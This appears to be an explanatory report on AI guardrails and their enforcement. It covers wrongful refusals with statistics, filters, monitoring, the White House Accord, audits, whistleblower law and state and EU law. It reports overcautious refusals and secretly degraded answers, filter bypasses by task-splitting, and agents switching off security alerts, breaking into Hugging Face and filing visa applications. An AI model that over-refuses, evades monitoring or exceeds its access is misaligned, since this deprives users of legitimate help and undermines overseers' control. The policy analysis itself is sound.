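A safeguard that holds for several hours against an expert is much less reassuring when nobody could repair the harm. If a model could give a novice everything needed to start a pandemic, that safeguard would be far too weak, however many ordinary users it stopped. The company would need to remove the ability or not release the model to the public.

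The most reliable limit on an agent is often to withhold access altogether. An agent that plans maintenance for a power station can work from a copy of the station's data, without any connection to the controls. Engineers would then have to carry out its plans themselves, which is slower and more expensive. An operator that gives the agent control anyway should at least keep an off switch that the agent can't reach and enough trained staff to run the station once the agent is off.

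## When guardrails restrict the people who use AI

A limit that stops an attacker usually stops some honest people too. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose may get the same refusal as a poisoner. Blocking a harmless or legitimate request like the nurse's is called a wrongful refusal. Each one may restrict freedom very little, but there can be a great many of them, and supporters of guardrails have to show that the guardrails protect more freedom than these refusals take away.

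### Mills's two grounds

The philosopher Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, argues that giving developers unrestricted authority to limit their products is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom. (This is a different Mills from the Axios reporter.) Mills accepts a guardrail only if it prevents accidental misuse or is a proportionate way to stop people from using the technology to violate other people's rights. Some misuse will get through, which Mills thinks is worth accepting for the sake of liberty.

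Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products to mix for a stubborn stain on the floor, not knowing that bleach and ammonia together give off a poisonous gas. A guardrail that stops the chatbot from suggesting that mixture helps the person do what they wanted, which was to clean the floor.

The argument depends on guardrails taking away freedom that users ought to have. As an example, the Tang Institute, which hosted Mills for a talk, says ChatGPT would refuse to write a story about the covid vaccine causing major health issues. One objection is that users can switch to another product. There is good evidence for this in biology. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave the same 141 research prompts to 19 models in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. So a biologist refused by one company's model can probably get help from another's. But some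 employers pay for only one model, and switching wouldn't help if a law made every company install the same filter.

Companies also have rights. A printer can turn down a pamphlet he finds disgusting, and it seems odd to say that an AI company must help with erotica. But a company can act within its legal rights and still treat its customers badly. In the talk, Mills distinguished guardrails that developers must install from those they may install, and asked whether any of them deserve praise. The company's case is strongest for a product with a narrow purpose, such as a homework helper that won't discuss dating, and much weaker for a general-purpose model that millions of people need for their work.

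Mills's list of two reasons may also be too short. John Stuart Mill exempted children from his defence of liberty, and most people would want a chatbot to treat a 12-year-old differently from an adult. That exception is easy to add to Mills's view, but the company then has to find out which users are children. Adults who harm only themselves are a harder problem.

### Four requests

Guardrails are easiest to justify when someone asks for instructions to make a weapon. Refusing to explain how to grow a deadly virus protects other people's right to live, and hardly anyone has a good reason to ask, though some scientists do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks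 everything about toxins would protect possible victims of an attack, but it would also block research that could help future patients.

A novelist who wants a violent scene isn't violating anyone's rights or misusing the chatbot by accident, so on Mills's view a company shouldn't ban violent fiction. But attackers can pretend to be novelists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the request looked like an academic or historical exercise. The sensible approach is to limit what the scene contains. A character can build a bomb without the author listing the quantities, and few readers would mind the omission.

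OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5, which it trained to judge whether its answer would be safe instead of guessing what the user intended. The company reports that this made answers safer and more helpful than those of an older model trained to refuse.

A security researcher who asks for an exploit is harder to help, because the exploit itself is dangerous. Anthropic considers whether a technique helps attackers or defenders more. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that programmers write, because defenders usually have it. It won't look for flaws in compiled programs, the version customers receive, because attackers more often work with those. This is a reasonable interpretation of "proportionate", but a hospital that buys infusion pumps may only have the compiled program, so its engineer could not use Fable 5.1 to check the pumps' software for flaws.

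Neither of Mills's grounds clearly covers a suicidal user. An adult who asks for a painless way to die has not misunderstood the technology and isn't threatening anyone else. Taken literally, Mills's view seems to give the company no reason to refuse, which most people would find hard to accept. A defender could reply with John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, whom a passer-by may pull back because the walker doesn't want to fall into the river. Many suicidal crises pass, so the request may not reflect what the person will want next week. But this reply uses "accidental" in a sense much broader than its usual meaning, and it would be clearer to add a third, narrow ground for people whose judgment a crisis has impaired. That ground would not cover a terminally ill patient asking about assisted dying in a country where it is legal.

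Refusal is also a poor way to help someone in a crisis, and a company can do better while barely restricting other users. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of them (±14 points). That rose to 94% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app. The instructions barely increased refusals of harmless questions on the subject, from none to 0.45%.

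### A million wrong stops a day

The burden on users depends mostly on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, it blocks about ten harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. If only 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, it blocks about 105. At a billion requests a day, that second rate would mean blocking 9,500 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones daily.

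Whether this is proportionate depends on how much each wrongly blocked user loses. If each loses a minute rewording the question, other people lose 105 minutes for every dangerous request stopped. That is worthwhile if even a few of those dangerous requests would have led to serious attacks. If each loses four hours of work, the total is 420 hours, which is much harder to justify when the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

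A second check can reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a slower and more careful program reviews everything the filter flags, confirms 95% of the dangerous requests and releases 95% of the harmless ones. The number of harmless requests blocked falls from a million to about 50,000, but 475 more dangerous requests get through. The second program may also make the same mistakes as the first. If it releases only half of the harmless requests, 500,000 people a day still get a wrongful refusal.

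With verified access, the company checks the person instead of the request. Suppose half of the million mistakes affect professionals such as biologists and security engineers, and the company verifies enough of them to prevent four-fifths of those mistakes. There would be 400,000 fewer wrongful refusals, and attackers would gain nothing unless some of them got verified too.

| Design | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless per dangerous |
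|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter alone | 9,500 | 1,000,000 | 105 |
| Second check releases 95% of harmless requests | 9,025 | 50,000 | 5.5 |
| Second check releases half of them | 9,025 | 500,000 | 55 |
| Filter with verified access | 9,500 | 600,000 | 63 |

People could do the second check instead of a program. If each flagged request took two minutes to review, the companies would need about 4,200 reviewers working eight hours a day, all reading strangers' conversations.

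### Measured rates of wrongful refusal

Current models rarely refuse harmless questions just because the subject is sensitive. In Anthropic's tests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, recent Claude models refused between 0% and 1.54% of such questions. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% when given the consumer app's instructions and none without them. But Anthropic ran these tests without the separate filters it uses in production, so the figures leave out an important source of wrongful refusals.

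Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model.

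The filters have since become more precise. In August, Anthropic reported that retraining the biology filter had cut these diversions by about 85%, although requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that programmers using Claude Code can expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Neither percentage shows how many harmless requests the filters still block. The effect on programmers is clearer from a coding test reported on the same page, in which Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

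Weidener and colleagues independently tested guardrails on biology prompts. Each set of three prompts used the same protein-design task with a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ and a protein from a source such as a listed bioterrorism agent. On a subset of 12 harmless prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Opus 4.7 was also much worse than earlier versions at separating harmless from risky prompts and no better at detecting the risky ones, so on this test, at least, users lost access without any added safety.

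Refusing more often did not make a model better at distinguishing prompts by risk. xAI's Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate. The test used only twelve prompts, the models are a few releases old, and the researchers work at a company whose staff had run into such refusals. Still, the comparison with Grok suggests that a company could refuse fewer honest biologists without helping more of the dishonest ones.

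Some restrictions look disproportionate even by Anthropic's own account. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filter should have blocked, and the government responded with export controls. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the discovery, but if its tests were right, the new filter hindered honest programmers while taking very little away from attackers.

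*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on LessWrong, offers a good reply to complaints about strict filters. It argues that without filters, the company would have withheld the new model and the public would have had only the older Opus model. Someone whom the filter sends back to Opus 5% of the time is therefore still better off than someone who uses Opus all the time. This justifies having a filter if the company really would have withheld the model, but it doesn't justify every mistake the filter makes.

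The reply also doesn't help someone who needs an answer during an attack. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that refusals slow security teams down while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Hugging Face was able to switch to an open-weight model in July because hosting such models is its business. Most organisations lack that expertise, so Bianco advises them to measure how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready. OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than its earlier ones, but OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which saves time when that model is good enough.

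### Monitoring and identity checks

Better filtering often requires a company to know more about its users. Testers hired by Anthropic got past Fable 5.1's filter by splitting forbidden tasks into harmless pieces, although they needed a second model to complete an attack. To detect this kind of splitting, a company has to store conversations and compare them.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes Anthropic's rules for the user data it keeps. The company says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, logs every time a person looks at it, and doesn't use it to train new models. These protections are useful, but users have to trust the company to apply them, and someone who wants to ask about an abortion or a crime they witnessed may decide not to. Anthropic has since developed a system that lets business customers, but not ordinary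 subscribers, store their data on computers they control and do any human review themselves.

Monitoring can also change the answers people get. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This spares everyone else some refusals, but a student who asked many questions about malware for a course could be flagged and get a less useful chatbot. If the company gave no explanation and allowed no appeal, the student would depend entirely on its goodwill.

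Restrictions are much worse when they are secret. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to degrade answers to requests that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models, without telling the user. After an outcry, it switched to openly sending those requests to a weaker model. People who are openly refused at least know to look elsewhere, whereas a researcher who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may publish its mistakes.

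Verified access reduces wrongful refusals only for people who can get verified. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but the program is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for the less restricted model. A university laboratory can meet these conditions, but a retired programmer who looks for flaws in free software may not be able to.

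People can also lose access to AI when companies lack identity checks. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. With better checks, Americans would have kept their access, but every user would have had to prove their citizenship, even for routine tasks.

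### Political slant and fewer sellers

A low refusal rate can hide political bias. Suppose people ask a model for 1,000 speeches in favour of more immigration and 1,000 against it, and it refuses 10 of one kind and 30 of the other. The overall refusal rate is only 2%, but one side is refused three times as often. Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. On Mills's view, a company should not refuse requests for political speech that violates nobody's rights, whichever side the speech favours. Companies could make bias easier to detect by publishing refusal rates for matched requests, such as speeches for and against immigration.

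Strict rules may also leave users with fewer companies to choose from. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff between teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards, which a start-up can't do. If safeguards cost €20 million a year, a company with 100 million users pays 20 cents per user, and one with 100,000 users pays €200. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the costly duties only to the most capable models. If they don't, small companies may leave the market, and users will find it harder to get away from a bad guardrail by switching companies.

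### A right to compute

Some American legislators want to protect people from government limits on computing. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one.

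Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) limits government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes. Where these actions infringe the rights to property and free expression, they must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The state would have to show that it is pursuing a goal of the highest importance and that no milder rule would achieve it.

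Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computational resources broadly, to include hardware, software, networks and machine learning. The interests it counts as compelling include stopping fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Anyone who lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy. The bill's original title referred to "shutdown capabilities" for such facilities, but the final act doesn't require them.

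Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services, reports a complaint that the act doesn't rule out age checks. These checks remain legal if the state can meet the test, so the act protects people less than some of its supporters might want.

People who worry about disasters also have a reason to object. A state might struggle to prove that restricting a dangerous model was "demonstrably necessary" before the model had hurt anyone, because the best proof would be the disaster itself. Courts might accept test results or expert forecasts instead, but the act doesn't define how much evidence is enough.

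The act's protection has other limits. It can't override federal law, and a later legislature can repeal it. It covers only "lawful purposes", so the state may be able to avoid the test by making a purpose illegal, though a court might reject that tactic. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home would have some protection against a state ban, but the act doesn't help a biologist whom a chatbot wrongly refuses, because it binds only state and local government. If Montana tried to make the chatbot's owner refuse fewer requests, the owner might even use the act to defend its filter, since it owns the computers.

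## Enforcement by the companies, their boards and outside auditors

The company that runs a filter is usually the first to know if it blocks too many biologists or too few attackers, and is often the only one that can change it. Most enforcement of AI guardrails therefore happens inside companies, which sometimes have to enforce limits that cost them money.

Enforcement requires someone who sees the breach, someone with the authority to stop it, and a penalty for whoever committed it. A food inspector who finds rats in a restaurant can close the kitchen, and the owner loses a week's income. If the inspector could only inspect, an owner with a full dining room might do nothing about the rats.

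### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

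The accord has four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from getting into other people's systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

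The OpenAI agent that switched off alerts to the security team shows how the layers could work together. Under the accord, a control should have blocked the change, and if it didn't, the internal team should have noticed that the alerts had stopped. The auditor should have tested whether an agent could switch them off, and the board committee should have made sure somebody fixed the fault.

The accord set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force on 3 December.

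| Layer | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| Internal team | In place by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a test or a release |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, when the audit ends, who sees the findings |
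| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it finds a breach |

An auditor who starts on 31 December is unlikely to finish within a month, so the first board reviews will probably rely on what the company says about itself. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies will hire one "to monitor model safety". These jobs differ because every control could work as designed while the model remained dangerous in a way that no control was designed to address.

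The accord helps most with detecting breaches, since more people will be looking for them. It does less to stop them, because no outsider gains the power to halt a release. The federal pre-release review created in June is voluntary and doesn't give agencies that power either, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties either. The task force later took a harsher tone, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) describes. It told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The warning may frighten a company, but the accord gives the government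 no way to enforce it.

### The case for self-policing

Self-policing is quick. The companies had a signed text and a timetable within about ten weeks, while the European Union's duties on high-risk systems, which became law in 2024, do not yet apply. Companies also know their own models better than any regulator, and can change a control the day after they find a flaw.

The companies also have reputations to protect. Huang said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned", and a business whose agents break into strangers' computers will probably lose customers. But this pressure works only for failures that customers hear about, and it works badly for risks to people who aren't customers.

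A shared agreement has an advantage over separate promises. If only one company pays for audits, it may fall behind its rivals, but if all six pay, none loses ground to the others. Companies that didn't sign, including those in China, can still undercut them.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg agreed with Amodei, saying that the accord wasn't "the only thing that we will ever do", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

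Sacks has a point, because six rivals who disagree about the dangers have signed up to the same duties, and an employee or a journalist can now hold them to the text. But a company that accepts responsibility should also expect consequences when it fails, and the accord sets none. Several of the practices weren't new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the top laboratories already had controls of this kind and that they don't always work, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

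Voluntary promises probably work best when companies expect a law if they break them. The accord mentions that its measures might one day become laws or regulations. But the threat of a law became less believable on the day of the signing, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

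### How companies kept earlier promises

Five of the six signatories had made similar promises before. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, have outsiders test their models before release and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Others joined later, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced that Apple had become the sixteenth company to do so.

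*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Scores based on disclosure can't distinguish a company that broke its promise from one that kept it quietly, and there are good reasons not to publish the details of a security system. But the scores do show that the public had no way to check much of what the companies promised.

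In 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received close to that share and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then the team had broken up. Anthropic's promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind lasted longer, but the company replaced it in February 2026.

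Companies sometimes report their own failures. In September 2026, OpenAI used a new reporting framework to disclose six cases of troubling behaviour by its models, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Outsiders would probably never have learned of these cases otherwise. But OpenAI wrote the framework and decides which cases fall under it.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

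On the day the companies signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had ignored a safety warning. Business Standard published part of the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

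*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, includes OpenAI's response. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

OpenAI later said that its usual monitoring would probably have flagged the agents, which suggests that the two employees were right to be worried, although the emails don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The employees told people who could stop the tests, but those people had a launch date to meet and faced no immediate consequences for ignoring the warning.

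Employees also told the *Times* that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, made many everyday security decisions. Brockman then signed the accord for OpenAI. The summary doesn't identify who answered the two emails, but the accord lets the same executives run the controls and set release dates.

### What a board can do

The board committee is the accord's best answer to this problem because the internal team can take warnings to it when executives dismiss them. This works only if the team reports to the committee directly, without an executive editing its reports first.

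OpenAI already had something similar. In September 2024, it gave a safety committee of its board the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. But the company's leadership was to brief the committee on its evaluations, so the directors relied on the people they were supervising for information. The committee's main power was also over releases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

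A board's legal authority may have little force in practice. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The directors could not keep the company together without Altman, and he was back within five days.

Directors also need a reason to use their power. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Gary Marcus says OpenAI's management should go and the board should be liable if it does nothing. Boeing offers a partial precedent. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid, which removed much of the deterrent. The money went to Boeing, because shareholders bring such suits on the company's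 behalf.

### What would make an audit mean something

The main weakness of the accord's third layer, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, is that nobody has defined who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is correct.

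Auditors, like regulators, need access to the models as well as the documents. To find out whether an agent can switch off its own monitoring, an auditor has to give it the chance to do so on the systems the company uses. The company also has to give the auditor access to its strongest internal models, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that nobody outside the company could buy.

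Independence is harder to arrange, as financial auditing shows. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. An auditor who objected to Enron's accounts risked losing both fees. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a public board to inspect auditors.

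This helped, but it didn't make audits reliable. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in roughly 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they pick riskier ones to review. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for about a decade before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts didn't exist. Establishing that an AI model has no dangerous behaviors is much harder than checking how much money is in a bank account.

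Who pays the auditor may matter as much as the rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The six signatories could copy this arrangement by paying into a fund and letting someone else choose each company's auditor. Because so few firms are qualified, a randomly chosen auditor might often already work for a rival, so the scheme would also need strict confidentiality rules.

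Published findings would let customers and researchers judge an audit. A report on a security flaw should stay secret until the company fixes the flaw, but the auditor can still publish what the audit covered, what it left out and how many serious problems remain. The European Union's Digital Services Act already works roughly like this for the largest online platforms. They must pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a version of the report. Their auditors can't have sold them related services in the previous year.

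Financial audits also have force because a company generally can't sell shares to the public without audited accounts. Under the accord, an AI company can release its model immediately after receiving a terrible report.

### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Some reformers want governments to license private verifiers. Legislators would decide which outcomes matter, such as keeping the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon below a set level. Competing private firms would work out how to test for those outcomes, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm that did the job badly. This would leave the choice of goals to elected legislators while giving the technical work to firms that can afford to hire technical experts.

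A California bill of 2025, SB 813, would have let AI developers earn certification from such bodies and gain some protection in lawsuits, but the legislature did not pass it that year. The protection would have given companies a reason to take part, but it would also have made it harder for people hurt by a certified model to win compensation. Companies might also shop for the most lenient verifier, as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the competition that is supposed to make the system work.

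Insurers, unlike auditors, lose their own money when they are wrong. If a company has a 1% yearly chance of causing €500 million in damage, the expected loss is €5 million a year, and an insurer might charge €7 million to cover it. A better control that halved the risk could cut the premium to €3.5 million, so the company would save money if the control cost less than €3.5 million a year. Boiler insurers used this logic in the 19th century when they sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers.

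A market of this kind has begun to form. The start-up AIUC, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, released an audit standard in 2025. Desai reports that America's accounting institute now offers it together with an established security examination, and that the agents undergo new tests every quarter. Frequent testing makes sense because a model can change much faster than a set of accounts. But Deutscher notes that several prominent AI companies helped to develop the standard, so the companies being tested had some say in its requirements.

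Insurance works much less well for disasters. No insurer could pay for €500 billion of damage, so a policy would cover at most, say, €1 billion, and the premium would not reflect the other €499 billion. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there are none for the worst AI risks. Insurers can do the most about mistaken refunds and leaked customer data, which companies already have good reasons to prevent.

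### Protecting people who speak up

Unlike auditors, employees are at the company every day. The public knows about the ignored warnings at OpenAI because workers spoke to the press without authorisation.

Others speak only after leaving. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years, helped draft its risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. In October he published a critical essay in *The Atlantic*, arguing that the era of trial and error was over and that AI laboratories should adopt layered safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. His experience makes the essay hard to dismiss, but by resigning he gave up his chance to change the next safety report from inside the company.

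Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

California has since given some of these workers legal protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning like the one at OpenAI should then reach the board even if executives want to withhold it.

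The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, so an ordinary engineer who happens to find a problem may have to rely on more general laws. It protects reports to managers and public authorities, but not leaks to a newspaper. The two OpenAI employees would also have had to argue that poor monitoring during tests was already a "specific and substantial" danger, which was much easier to show after the attack than before it. An employee who takes a well-founded warning to a public authority achieves little unless that authority can order the company to stop.

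## Enforcement by legislatures, regulators and courts

Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to order a company to take a dangerous frontier model off the market. California's and New York's AI laws give no official that power. The US government has held back particular models through export controls and private requests, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Most American enforcement therefore depends on lawsuits under much older laws.

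### Three laws on frontier models

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand a company's documents, run its own tests on a general-purpose model, and order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine the model's maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices such as social scoring, the maximum fine is 7% or €35 million, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on Auton AI News.

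The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the digital omnibus. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the omnibus also gave it oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But the omnibus delayed most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the act will take full effect only in 2028. The omnibus simplified the duties of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU gained time without fixing what Raposo considers overregulation.

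For now, OpenAI has enforceable duties under the EU AI Act as the maker of a model, while an employer that uses that model to reject applicants mostly does not. In December 2027, the employer may face more duties than it expects. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a company that puts someone else's AI system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of the system's maker.

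California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to follow in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
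|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers above both of California's thresholds |
| Main duties | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Publish a framework and reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a more detailed framework and reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
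| Who enforces | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Cases so far | No publicly known fine | No publicly known case directly under the act | None, as it does not yet apply |

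These powers are so new that the empty last row is not strong evidence of weak enforcement. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate, had enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on its September agenda.

California can fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which makes those policies close to law. But this gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a vague promise is hard to break. New York tries to prevent this by requiring companies to describe their measures "in detail".

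The states define a critical incident more narrowly than the term suggests. The definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in certain tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the agents were taking a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

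New York nearly had a much stronger law. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. In negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed and the fines cut by 90%. California, by contrast, expanded its oversight in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, the bill on private verifiers that had failed the year before, and a companion bill. Together they set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

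### What Washington has done

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has put little in place of their laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to make some federal funding depend on states' compliance. It exempted some kinds of law, including those on child safety. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo set up a team the next month whose primary mandate, according to Mondaq, is to challenge state laws. The memo repeated the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

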